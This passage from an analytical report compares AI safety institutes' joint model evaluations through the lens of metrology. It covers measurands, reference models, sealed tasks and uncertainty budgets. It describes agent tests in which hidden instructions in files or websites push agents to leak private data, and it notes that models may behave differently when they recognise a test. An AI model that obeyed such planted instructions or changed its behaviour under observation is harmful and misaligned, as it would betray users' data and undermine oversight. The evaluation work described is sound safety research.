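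Singapore also repeated some of its own tests, running them three times in English and twice in Japanese. Vij and colleagues considered the results consistent enough to analyse only one run, but they do not say how much the scores varied.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes in a shorter account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), without giving scores. The UK tested Mistral Large on two benchmarks, giving it ten attempts at each task. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, was run in English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. A French benchmark with 13,000 prompts required 130,000 attempts.

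Other members analysed the logs with Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Agreeing on the software and prompts beforehand saved much of the time the institutes had spent reconciling their methods in the Llama exercise. It also meant nobody could tell whether another institute would have got the same result with its own tools.

### AI agents, fraud and data leakage

The Network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one on fraud and data leakage and the other on hacking. The listed participants include every Network member except the United States, although the hacking part used an American version of Cybench.

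Singapore ran the core tests on fraud and data leakage centrally, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as creating a fake identity. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%.

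France tried a different model and different instructions for the automated judge. Korea tested one of Singapore's two models at eleven temperature settings and found no significant effect, but the report does not compare Korea's scores with Singapore's.

In this exercise, the organisers improved on the language exercise by keeping the automated verdicts off the main sheet that the human graders used. The human graders and automated judges still disagreed more often than in the language exercise. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the disagreement at about 23% for one automated judge and 28% for the other. Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to follow a long series of actions. When an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having partly complied, while some automated judges passed it because it had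 not finished.

The chapter on Farsi gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the chapter on French gives it as 60% for the same run. The report does not explain the difference. The two teams may have differed in how they treated tasks without a clear verdict, which would be enough to cause it.

### Three institutes share the hacking tests

For the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that these three members ran the agents. They first ran baseline tests, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to make sure their systems were consistent. They then divided up the settings that each institute would change.

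The baseline tests could have been used to compare the institutes, but Seah and colleagues break down the scores by model and benchmark, not by institute. The exercise therefore cannot show whether the three would have reported different results. It could even hide a difference, because the effect of a fault in one institute's system would look like an effect of the settings that institute was testing. The main statistical analysis has terms for the model, benchmark, temperature, tokens, prompts and tools, but none for the institute.

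The institutes could probably still answer the question from the baseline data. On Intercode, ten attempts at each of 79 tasks give 790 attempts per model. The variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt is at most 0.25. If two institutes ran the same tasks and their results differed only by chance, the expanded uncertainty of the difference between their scores would be at most 2√(2 × 0.25/790), or about 5 percentage points. A fault as large as the one that lowered Singapore's GSM8K score by 6.3 points would therefore be large enough to notice.

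### Attempts, temperature and token limits

The three institutes found that the uncertainty of the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. On about half of the Intercode tasks, models E and F each succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck. An institute could probably have halved the cost by stopping after five attempts, at least for these two models.

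Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next word. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F's performance hardly changed. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, although it tried many more distinct actions. Seah and colleagues suspect that other settings explain the difference between the models. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely next tokens, and its system also cut off the least likely of these, while Model E had no such limits. Two institutes that agreed on a temperature but overlooked these settings would not have tested under the same conditions.

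The report's list of key findings reverses this result. It states that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. Two separate analyses in the body of the report indicate that Model E declined, so the letters were almost certainly swapped in the list. The mistake matters little in practice because the models are anonymous and old, but a government that accepted a foreign institute's summary without reading the evidence could make the same kind of mistake about a more important model.

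Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. The institutes warned that more capable models might make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit could underestimate them. They recommend finding out before the main test begins at what point extra tokens stop helping.

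Rewording the prompt or removing one tool also had no significant effect in the main analysis, but on SQuAD2.0 the choice of prompt probably accounted for most of a difference of almost ten points. The settings that institutes need to agree on therefore depend on the test and the model, so institutes cannot copy a list from an earlier exercise.

### Faults that every participant shares

Faults in the hacking tests caused some of the failures. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents had to download a file, but their isolated test environment could not reach it, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could often have worked around these problems, so not every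 such failure was due to the environment.

Comparing the three institutes' scores would not have exposed the wrong file name, because all three used the same task. Key comparisons in metrology have the same limitation. However, the AI institutes found these faults by reading transcripts, which have no equivalent in metrology. An arrangement for AI could use this advantage if institutes shared their transcripts as well as their scores.

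### Since July 2025

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) still counts three published joint exercises by the Network. In July 2026, AISI announced that the members would next work on best practice for agents but did not mention another joint test.

Adan and colleagues also examined what each of the ten members did in the exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya began by grading answers and later wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but there is no record of it running a model. The exercises therefore provide no evidence of how a Kenyan test result would compare with a British one, and another country would need that evidence to recognise a Kenyan result. This gap does not reflect on the quality of Kenya's work.

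The most useful later test involved only two members, the Korean and Singaporean institutes. They checked whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) announced in January that they had finished. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

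The two institutes agreed on 12 tasks and on what counted as correct and safe behaviour. Each then built its own test environment, partly to see whether using different environments would change the findings. In Singapore's version, the agent and a simulated user took turns, while in Korea's the agent had to decide when to consult the user. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and safe in every task.

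This design is closer to a key comparison than anything in the Network's three exercises, because metrologists also measure the same object with their own equipment. But it is less controlled than a key comparison. If the Korean and Singaporean scores for an agent differ, the cause could be the simulated user, the tools or the automated judge, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

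Baek and colleagues made the grading less ambiguous. For example, their graders checked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". An agent that breaks down before it sends an email cannot leak anything in it, so an unreliable test environment can make an agent look safe. The institutes therefore left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately. Anyone comparing two institutes' safety scores would also need those counts, because a score of 100% could be based on ten opportunities to leak data or on only two.

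## Defining what an AI evaluation measures

Two institutes can compare their results only if they try to measure the same quantity. Metrologists therefore define this quantity, the measurand, before they assess the accuracy of a measurement. The AI institutes had this problem in 2024, when their reading scores for one model differed by almost ten points, largely because each had prompted it differently. Adding more questions would have made each score more precise without bringing the scores closer together.

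### Quantities that depend on the method

A steel bar has the same length whether a laboratory measures it with a laser or a micrometer, so each institute in a key comparison can choose its own method.

Hardness doesn't work this way. A hard metal resists denting, but there are many ways to dent a metal and no single amount of resistance for an instrument to find. On the Rockwell C scale, which engineers use for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a force of 98 newtons, raises the force to 1,471 newtons for a few seconds and then returns to 98. The hardness number depends on *h*, the extra depth in millimetres that the cone has gained between the first reading and the last:

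HRC = 100 − *h*/0.002

An extra depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60 on the Rockwell C scale. The same steel measures about 700 on the Vickers scale, where the machine presses a pyramid into the surface and the operator measures the width of the dent. Neither number is more correct, because each procedure defines its own quantity.

The octane number of petrol is a closer parallel to AI evaluation, because two procedures are meant to measure the same property, resistance to uncontrolled burning in an engine. One runs a test engine at 600 revolutions per minute, and the other runs it at 900 with a hotter mixture. Ordinary European petrol scores about 95 in the first test and 85 in the second. A buyer who compared a first-test score from one country with a second-test score from another would think the fuels differed even if they were identical.

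Metrology can handle quantities defined by a measurement procedure, such as hardness. National institutes hold key comparisons for hardness, and the forces, lengths and times in the procedure are traceable to SI units. But the institutes can't choose their own methods, so agreement between their Rockwell results shows only that each carried out the procedure properly.

### Why most AI scores resemble hardness

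Some properties of an AI system are physical quantities, such as the energy it uses to answer a question. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that metrology can supply the methods for measuring hardware, while measuring a model's behaviour has more in common with psychometrics. Psychologists use psychometrics to infer traits they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, from test answers. Perrier argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose.

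Most of the scores that governments care about are like hardness, in that what is measured depends on the test procedure. A model has a definite chance of solving each hacking task, as real as the length of a bar, but only for a given prompt, set of tools and token limit. If the prompt changes, so does the chance of success, and the evaluator is measuring a different quantity.

Even a single test can measure more than one quantity. A score on 200 hacking tasks could describe how the model did on those 200, or estimate how it would do on all tasks of that kind. The estimate is more uncertain, because the 200 might be unusually easy. NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for evaluations, makes a similar point about two measures of accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov, the two may differ and need separate calculations.

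### What the protocol has to fix

If the method defines the quantity being measured, the evaluation protocol is part of the definition. The table lists what the protocol must specify and draws mainly on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the Network's July 2026 guidance.

| Element | What to specify | How a change could alter the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serving | Exact version, provider, context length, numerical precision | A provider may serve a compressed copy that is less capable |
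| Task set | Benchmark version and the tasks that count | Dropping broken tasks changes the average difficulty |
| Prompts | Instructions, worked examples, answer format | Clearer instructions may raise the score |
| Tools | Software and internet access | A model with internet access may look up the answers |
| Limits | Tokens, attempts and reasoning effort | A model may run out of tokens before it finishes |
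| Safeguards | On or off, and any jailbreak used | With safeguards on, refusals can hide what the model can do |
| Scorer | Rubric, and the judge model and its version | A stricter judge fails more answers |
| Aggregation | How several attempts become one score | Counting the best attempt rewards luck |

Evaluators should also record sampling settings such as temperature. Even with these settings fixed and the temperature at zero, a model's answers can vary, for instance because of how a provider groups users' requests into batches.

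No protocol can specify everything. Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand. For example, if a drawing gives the diameter of a 50 mm steel shaft but no temperature, and workshops range from 15 to 25 °C, the diameter varies by about 0.006 mm, which a better micrometer can't remove. Similarly, the definition "the F1 score on SQuAD2.0" leaves the prompt open, and in 2024 the prompt mattered far more than the choice of questions. A protocol is detailed enough when the remaining choices affect the score much less than the other sources of uncertainty do. Institutes can check this by varying those choices in trial runs.

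The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Imagine that model A always solves the same 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, while model B has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Their expected scores depend on how the evaluator combines the attempts:

| A task counts as solved if the model succeeds in | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 20% |
| Most of five attempts | 40% | 6% |
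| At least one of ten attempts | 40% | 89% |
| All ten attempts | 40% | about 0% |

Model A is better by three of these rules and much worse by the other. Perrier, drawing on the mathematical theory of measurement, describes a scale as a way of matching numbers to a relation such as "is at least as capable as". Here, whether that relation holds between two models depends on the rule someone chooses. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked needs only one success in ten, so the third rule suits a government worried about attacks, while a hospital would prefer the last rule. In a comment on NIST's draft guidance, researchers at Princeton similarly argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective.

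### Identical settings or best effort

Fixing every setting makes scores comparable, but it can understate what some models can do. Suppose an institute gives models P and Q the same prompt, and P solves 50% of its hacking tasks while Q solves 30%. Q does badly because the prompt describes the tools in a format that Q handles poorly. When the institute adjusts the prompt for each model, P solves 52% and Q solves 60%. Both comparisons are accurate, but a government that saw only the first would wrongly treat P as the greater hacking risk, since attackers can adjust their prompts too.

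An alternative is to elicit each model's best performance. The score then depends on the evaluator's skill, and a less experienced institute might get only 45% from Q. A low score could mean that the model can't do the tasks or that the evaluator didn't work out how to get it to do them.

The usual reference value, a weighted mean of the institutes' results, is therefore also wrong for a best-effort measurement. Suppose three institutes report 45%, 47% and 60% for model Q, each with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points. The weighted mean is 51%, and the chi-squared value is 14.7, far above the limit of 6.0. The organisers of a key comparison would treat 60% as the suspicious result and might leave it out of the reference value. But if the successes behind it are genuine, 60% is the best estimate of what Q can do, and the other two institutes have underestimated it even though they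 agree with each other.

The highest score could also overstate the model's ability. The model may find a solution file left in the test environment, or the evaluator may have adjusted the prompt until it suited those particular tasks. To prevent the second problem, the Network advises evaluators to divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, about 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

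This advice is sound, but it leaves few tasks for the final score when a benchmark is small. Only 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 tasks would remain. With ten tasks and a model that solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. If two institutes drew different sets of ten, the difference between their scores would have an expanded uncertainty of about 45 points, so the scores would almost never differ significantly. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. It also tells evaluators to make their own split if a benchmark has none, but institutes that want comparable results would need to agree on one split.

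Institutes could also include elicitation effort in the definition. The measurand might be the score that an evaluator reaches with 100 hours of staff time, a stated token budget and an agreed set of tuning tasks. The score would still depend on the evaluator's skill, but poorly funded and well-funded institutes would be trying to measure the same quantity. Some evaluators already use a language model to improve prompts automatically. If two institutes ran the same optimising program with the same budget, both could repeat the elicitation procedure, though a skilled attacker might still get a higher score.

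### What the Network has agreed

In a February 2026 statement published by AISI, the Network's members agreed that evaluations should estimate performance realistically. This might mean testing a model at its best or under expected real-world use, and the statement leaves that choice to the evaluator. Members also agreed that evaluators should state their objective beforehand, describe each evaluation and its elicitation separately, check transcripts for problems and report uncertainty. Two institutes could follow all these practices and still measure different things, but readers should be able to see the difference in their reports.

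Several questions the members left open also concern the measurand. One is whether to start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured characteristic could lead to harm. Another is how to test a whole AI system. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with filters, documents and other software, so testing the model alone does not measure the whole chatbot.

Two members had published advice on these questions by July, according to AISI. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. France's institute, INESIA, wrote about limited resources and recommended starting from the decision the evaluation will inform and asking which results would change it. That is a good way to choose a measurand, but it can make results harder to compare, because governments facing different decisions will choose different measurands.

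The July guidance addresses the elicitation dilemma by treating scoring and generation separately. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Generation, including prompts and settings, should be as standardised as the purpose requires. An evaluator testing whether a particular prompt works better for one model should keep the prompt constant, while one testing what a model is capable of should adapt it.

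This is probably the right division, since adapting the prompt can reveal a capability, but adapting the marking scheme to each model only makes the results harder to compare. It also lets an institute apply its own scorer to another institute's transcripts, without running the model again, to find out how much of a difference in their results comes from scoring.

However, the guidance defines comparability as comparison "across models, versions, or time points". It doesn't mention comparison between evaluators, which mutual recognition requires. It also lets evaluators refine their rubrics after seeing early answers. If two institutes refine the same rubric separately, they will end up with different scorers, even if each treats all its own models alike. To recognise each other's results, they would have to agree on the final rubric and on the exact version of any judge model.

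### Draft standards from NIST and ISO

Much of the Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI evaluation centre, released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the Network's July guidance still cites the draft.

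NIST's draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices were established and which were emerging, and which terms the field should standardise.

The TEVV-Athlon framework, a later draft that NIST (2026) announced in August, moves away from uniform protocols. It is meant to be "extensible, adaptable, and customizable" for many kinds of AI application. A company testing its own product needs that flexibility, but two institutes that each customised the framework would have no reason to expect comparable scores.

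A formal international standard could bind more countries to one method. In April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard would make results more reproducible and comparable. The committee responsible includes China and Germany, which were not founding members of the Network. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, is also contributing and describes the central question as what makes a benchmark useful.

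The project is at an early stage. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group. Singapore announced it as an international standard, but ISO lists it as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing or on which full agreement is not yet possible. Its scope is narrow, covering systems that take a text prompt and return text. The specification would help with chatbots and could give accreditation bodies an agreed method to assess laboratories against, but it seems to leave out agents that operate other software.

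### Severe risks and the gaps in the guidance

The Network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or propensities, or uplift studies. These are largely the evaluations that matter most for severe risks. A question-and-answer benchmark gives only indirect evidence of whether a model can carry out a long operation, whether its safeguards would stop a determined criminal, or how much it would help an amateur. The Network says it may cover the omitted evaluations later.

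Agent evaluations and safeguard tests both have a measurand (the quantity being measured) that is hard to define. For an agent, the definition has to include the test environment and the scaffold, which is the software that feeds the agent information and carries out its actions. The result of a safeguard test depends on how hard the testers try, so "no jailbreak found" means little unless the report also says that, for example, five experts tried for 200 hours.

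A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of a specific capability. The measured propensity depends on which requests the evaluator includes, so two institutes that choose different requests could get different results. A model may also behave differently when something in the test suggests that it is a test. The Network advises evaluators to report any sign of this, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Two institutes could then get closely matching results that don't reflect how the model behaves in use.

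Uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who have, for example, only internet search. Suppose 30% of the first group and 20% of the second complete a laboratory planning task. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but only for participants like these and for the search tools of that year. With 50 people in each group, the expanded uncertainty is about 17 points, so the result would not show that the model helped. Large studies are good candidates for recognition because they are expensive, but an institute would first have to decide whether foreign participants were similar enough to the people it worries about.

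Individual institutes are already working in these areas. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has sections on agent security and safeguards, according to its contents list. On 24 November 2026, the centre, now called CAISSI, opened a draft on uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. "SI" here apparently means superintelligence, not the system of units. The Network may eventually adopt this draft as a starting point, as it did with AI 800-2. Until then, a foreign institute has no agreed definition of uplift to use when comparing its results with American ones.

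The guidance also leaves out how to interpret scores, which is a separate problem. Even when a score is well defined, a government can't tell from it alone whether to be alarmed. If a model solves 55% of a set of hacking tasks, it helps to know whether a professional would solve 30% or 95%. Many evaluations lack such baselines, as NIST notes in a list of open questions about AI measurement.

### Does agreement show that a test is valid?

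Even if every member of the Network runs the same hacking test and gets 55%, the test might still be a poor measure of hacking. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that a scholar and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam. Ten institutes could all give the answer key that score, but their agreement wouldn't show that the exam measures knowledge.

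This objection is correct, and it also applies to hardness. Comparisons between institutes can establish that a steel measures 60 on the Rockwell C scale, but not that a gear made from it will last. Engineers learned from experience how hardness relates to wear. An institute could likewise recognise a foreign score as an accurate result of a stated protocol without accepting that the protocol measures hacking ability. This limited recognition would still be useful, because the institute would not have to repeat the test.

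Agreement between two institutes' scores also limits how valid their tests can be. In the simplest psychometric model, each institute's score is a true value plus an independent error of the same typical size. If the two institutes' scores across many AI models have a correlation *r*, neither institute's scores can correlate above √*r* with any real-world outcome that is unrelated to those errors. With *r* = 0.64, the limit is 0.8. Institutes whose scores barely correlate therefore can't both have a good test. A high *r* doesn't guarantee validity, though, because two institutes that copy the same bad test may have *r* close to 1 even if their scores predict nothing.

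A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends that benchmark designers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks and analyse the model's errors. The second recommendation would rule out a hacking test that models often fail because they format their answers wrongly. The Network's guidance cites this paper and asks evaluators to justify their tests in a similar way.

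Narrow definitions make it easier to tell what an evaluation measures. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint assessment of a Chinese model, published by the British and American institutes in July 2026. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model that is given a software vulnerability can develop a complete exploit for it. This definition is much clearer than "hacking ability", and it shows that the score leaves out finding the vulnerability, which an attacker may have to do first.

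Saxon and colleagues go further and would stop using measurements of general capabilities to decide whether to deploy a system. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount that didn't exist, and argue that a general benchmark was unlikely to predict that failure. A test built from the airline's rules could have checked for it. They also want tests that generate new tasks each time, so that models can't memorise the answers. Institutes could still compare results from such a test if they defined the measurand as the average score over all the tasks the generator can produce. But a government worried about misuse can't build its test from a list of rules as an airline can, because it doesn't know what an attacker will try.

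Institutes could test validity directly by building separate tests for the same skill, as Korea and Singapore did for data leakage. If the two tests ranked a range of models similarly, both would be more credible as measures of the skill, because a flaw in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. If the rankings differed, at least one test would be measuring something else. Institutes lose this check when they all follow one protocol, but they would still need comparisons under a shared protocol to see how well each institute carries it out.

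## Reference models, sealed tests and uncertainty

To compare how well they carry out a shared protocol, two institutes need to test something that stays the same between their measurements. Metrologists send round a gauge block or a silicon sphere. A commercial AI model is a poor substitute because its provider can change the software that runs it, or withdraw the model, between one institute's test and the next. Calibration laboratories also keep references of known value so they can check their own work at any time, but AI institutes have nothing similar.

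The idea of a reference standard for AI goes back at least to *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019), which treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose users should state its precision and the smallest difference it can detect. Its example is a set of similarity ratings for 353 word pairs, each rated by at least 13 people. The paper compares these ratings to the original metre rod because researchers judged AI systems against them. AI institutes could use a frozen model, a sealed set of tasks, stored transcripts or human performance as references, and each would check a different part of an evaluation.

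### A frozen model

Institutes could agree on one open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and use it for years because the file doesn't wear out. A checksum can confirm that two copies are identical. Suppose several institutes run the model on an agreed test and settle on a reference score of 62%, with an expanded uncertainty of 2 points. If a newcomer then gets 55%, something is probably wrong with its prompts, software or scoring. The newcomer's results would also be traceable in a limited sense, to an agreed procedure instead of a unit.

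A reference score would have exposed Singapore's 6.3-point fault in the 2024 maths test without its team seeing the other institutes' answers. The organisers would need to keep some reference scores secret until everyone had reported, as with the blind checks in key comparisons.

The institutes would have to freeze the software too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models in six inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. They kept the weights, settings and graphics processor the same and set the temperature to zero. Scores within one engine were usually identical across all twelve random seeds, but the best and worst engines typically differed by about 3 points. At the extreme, one model scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the standard engine and 61.9% in another. The choice of engine also changed one model's vulnerability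 to jailbreaks by 8.9 points.

Pape and colleagues trace these gaps partly to engines' default settings, which an institute can correct. The rest comes from tiny numerical differences that change one word and then everything after it. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) estimates that the engine can account for roughly 39% of the variability users see with default settings. A reference score is therefore valid only for one model on one version of an engine, with every setting recorded. Institutes should also compare individual answers, because the total score can hide differences. In the extreme case above, the two engines gave different answers to 27% of the questions, although their scores differed by only 17 points.

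A reference model must also react to faults as newer models do. Laboratory medicine calls this property commutability, meaning that a test responds to a reference sample as it does to patients' samples. For example, a weak reference model that stops early would never reach a token limit that cuts off a stronger model. An institute using that limit could then match the reference score and still underestimate the stronger model.

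A reference model becomes obsolete even though its file never changes. Of the 200 engines that Pape and colleagues surveyed, 44 had gone six months without an update to their main code, and graphics processors eventually go out of production. A fixed model will also fail almost every task in a test that is hard enough for new models, so its score will be near zero and can't reveal many faults. Institutes could run the old and new reference models side by side for a while before switching, much as linking institutes connect two key comparisons.

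### Sealed tasks and NIST's AITE programme

A frozen model doesn't help if the model under test was trained on the answers. When a benchmark's questions leak into training data, the score overstates what the model can do on new problems. Evaluators call this contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Some benchmarks already have private questions or answers, including *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German team's test for public administration.

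NIST runs a sealed test of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on that data. NIST publishes each model's scores with their uncertainties. The evaluation period began in August 2026, according to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

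AITE is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in which models interpret images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), human genome data and possible public emergencies, with 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials respectively. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example model. On the genome test, the model's average error rate was 0.561, with a 95% interval from 0.549 to 0.572. If this is the plain average of the two kinds of error, as the name suggests, random guessing would score 0.5, so the model did worse than guessing. The test is far from saturation, the point at which good models all score too high to be told apart. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

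AITE has a more basic limit for mutual recognition because NIST runs every test. The results can show how models compare, but not whether two evaluators would agree. Participation is open to anyone who accepts the rules, so a foreign institute could perhaps join as a data provider and have models tested on its own secret tasks, but it would then be relying on NIST's work without any check on it. To compare evaluators, NIST would have to let other institutes run the same sealed tasks, and every extra copy could leak. AITE's planned security also covers only unclassified data, which might exclude the most sensitive tests of biological or cyber hazards. NIST's *FAQs* adds that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

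Tasks can also leak when they are used, because an institute that tests a commercial model over the internet sends its questions to the provider's computers. Methods that keep both the model and the questions confidential would avoid this. In March 2026, NIST's AI centre agreed to research such methods with the non-profit OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

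A frozen model can help detect leaks, because it cannot have trained on tasks written after its release. Suppose it scores 40% on an old set of 500 sealed tasks and 38% on 500 new ones, so the new set is slightly harder. If a recent model scores 70% on the old tasks and 55% on the new, the extra drop of 13 points suggests that the old tasks have leaked. The institutes should then retire them. Dalerci and colleagues describe a proposal called PeerBench that would continuously replace secret tasks instead of waiting for a leak, and would run every model in an identical environment.

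Sealing a test also makes its mistakes harder to find, because only its custodians can check it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made agents look overconfident when they had in fact solved the task. The researchers could find these errors because they had access to the tasks.

### Stored transcripts

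Institutes can check their scoring separately by grading the same stored transcripts, without running a model. The Network already advises evaluators to keep records of both the model's work and the automated judge's grading. A shared set of transcripts would also need a correct verdict for each transcript.

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two AI judges compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same pair, and the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs. Both judges were small, older models, and Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so these rates of disagreement are probably higher than in ordinary grading.

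*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested stronger judges on 4,530 stored answers about solar cells. It measured agreement using κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the best judge had the correct answers and clear tolerances, κ was 0.98. Without the answers, κ fell to 0.56, and supplying relevant passages from the literature hardly helped. That judge also accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries.

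Experts can supply the correct verdicts in a moderate amount of time. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts review 496 transcripts of agents using software tools, which took 89 hours in total. At that pace, a reference set of 200 transcripts would take about 36 hours. The experts disagreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts on 92 transcripts (18.5%), though Vaghasiya and colleagues are promoting their own replacement benchmark and so had a motive to find faults.

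Such a set of transcripts would become outdated as agents began to work for longer and fail in new ways. If the institutes published it, future judge models might train on it and grade those transcripts more accurately than others. The institutes could add recent transcripts each year and keep some of the old ones to check whether a new version of a judge had become stricter.

### Human baselines

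The scores of human professionals can help a government interpret a model's score. They might also help two countries compare the difficulty of their task sets. If similar professionals score 60% on both sets, the sets should be about equally hard.

Two task sets that people rate as equally hard may not be equally hard for a model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of the report NIST AI 800-3, describes the results of 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty. In both cases, institutes need results from models, such as a frozen one, to show that two task sets are equally hard for AI.

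Human baselines are also imprecise. If the scores of 20 professionals have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average has an expanded uncertainty of about 9 points. Repeating the test on the same people wouldn't help much, because they would remember the tasks. Testing a new group would cost more money, and its members might have better AI assistants than the last group. Each participant could also leak the tasks if they are sealed.

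### An uncertainty budget for one score

With these references, an institute could begin to estimate each source of error separately, as metrologists do in an uncertainty budget. Suppose a model solves 50% of 80 hacking tasks:

| Source | What could have been different | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sampling | The choice of these 80 tasks | 5.6 | 31.25 |
| Repeated runs | Chance in the model's answers | 1.5 | 2.25 |
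| Scoring | The judge's mistakes | 2 | 4 |
| Elicitation | The evaluator's prompts and tools | 4 | 16 |
| Serving | The engine and hardware | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 7.4 | 54.5 |

The first figure is √(0.5 × 0.5/80), and the others are illustrative. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to 54.5, which gives a total of 7.4 points. The expanded uncertainty is about 15 points, so the institute should report 50 ± 15%. If a government has decided to act when a model reaches 60%, this result can't rule out that the model has already reached that level.

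Adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty slowly. To rule out 60%, the institute would need an expanded uncertainty below 10 points, which would take about 1,430 tasks if the other components stayed the same. If it first halved the elicitation uncertainty to 2 points, about 180 tasks would be enough. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds a related effect in simulations. As the number of tasks grows, ordinary confidence intervals become more likely to miss the true value, because they get narrower while the error from the choice of prompt and judge doesn't shrink.

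When two institutes use the same 80 tasks, task sampling does not contribute to the difference between their scores, which leaves each score with a standard uncertainty of √23.25, or 4.8 points. If the remaining errors are independent, the difference has an expanded uncertainty of 2√(2 × 23.25), or about 14 points. With different tasks, it would be about 21 points. The two institutes imagined at the outset, which reported 40% and 55%, would therefore narrowly disagree if they had used the same tasks but be consistent if they had used different ones.

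### How realistic the figures are

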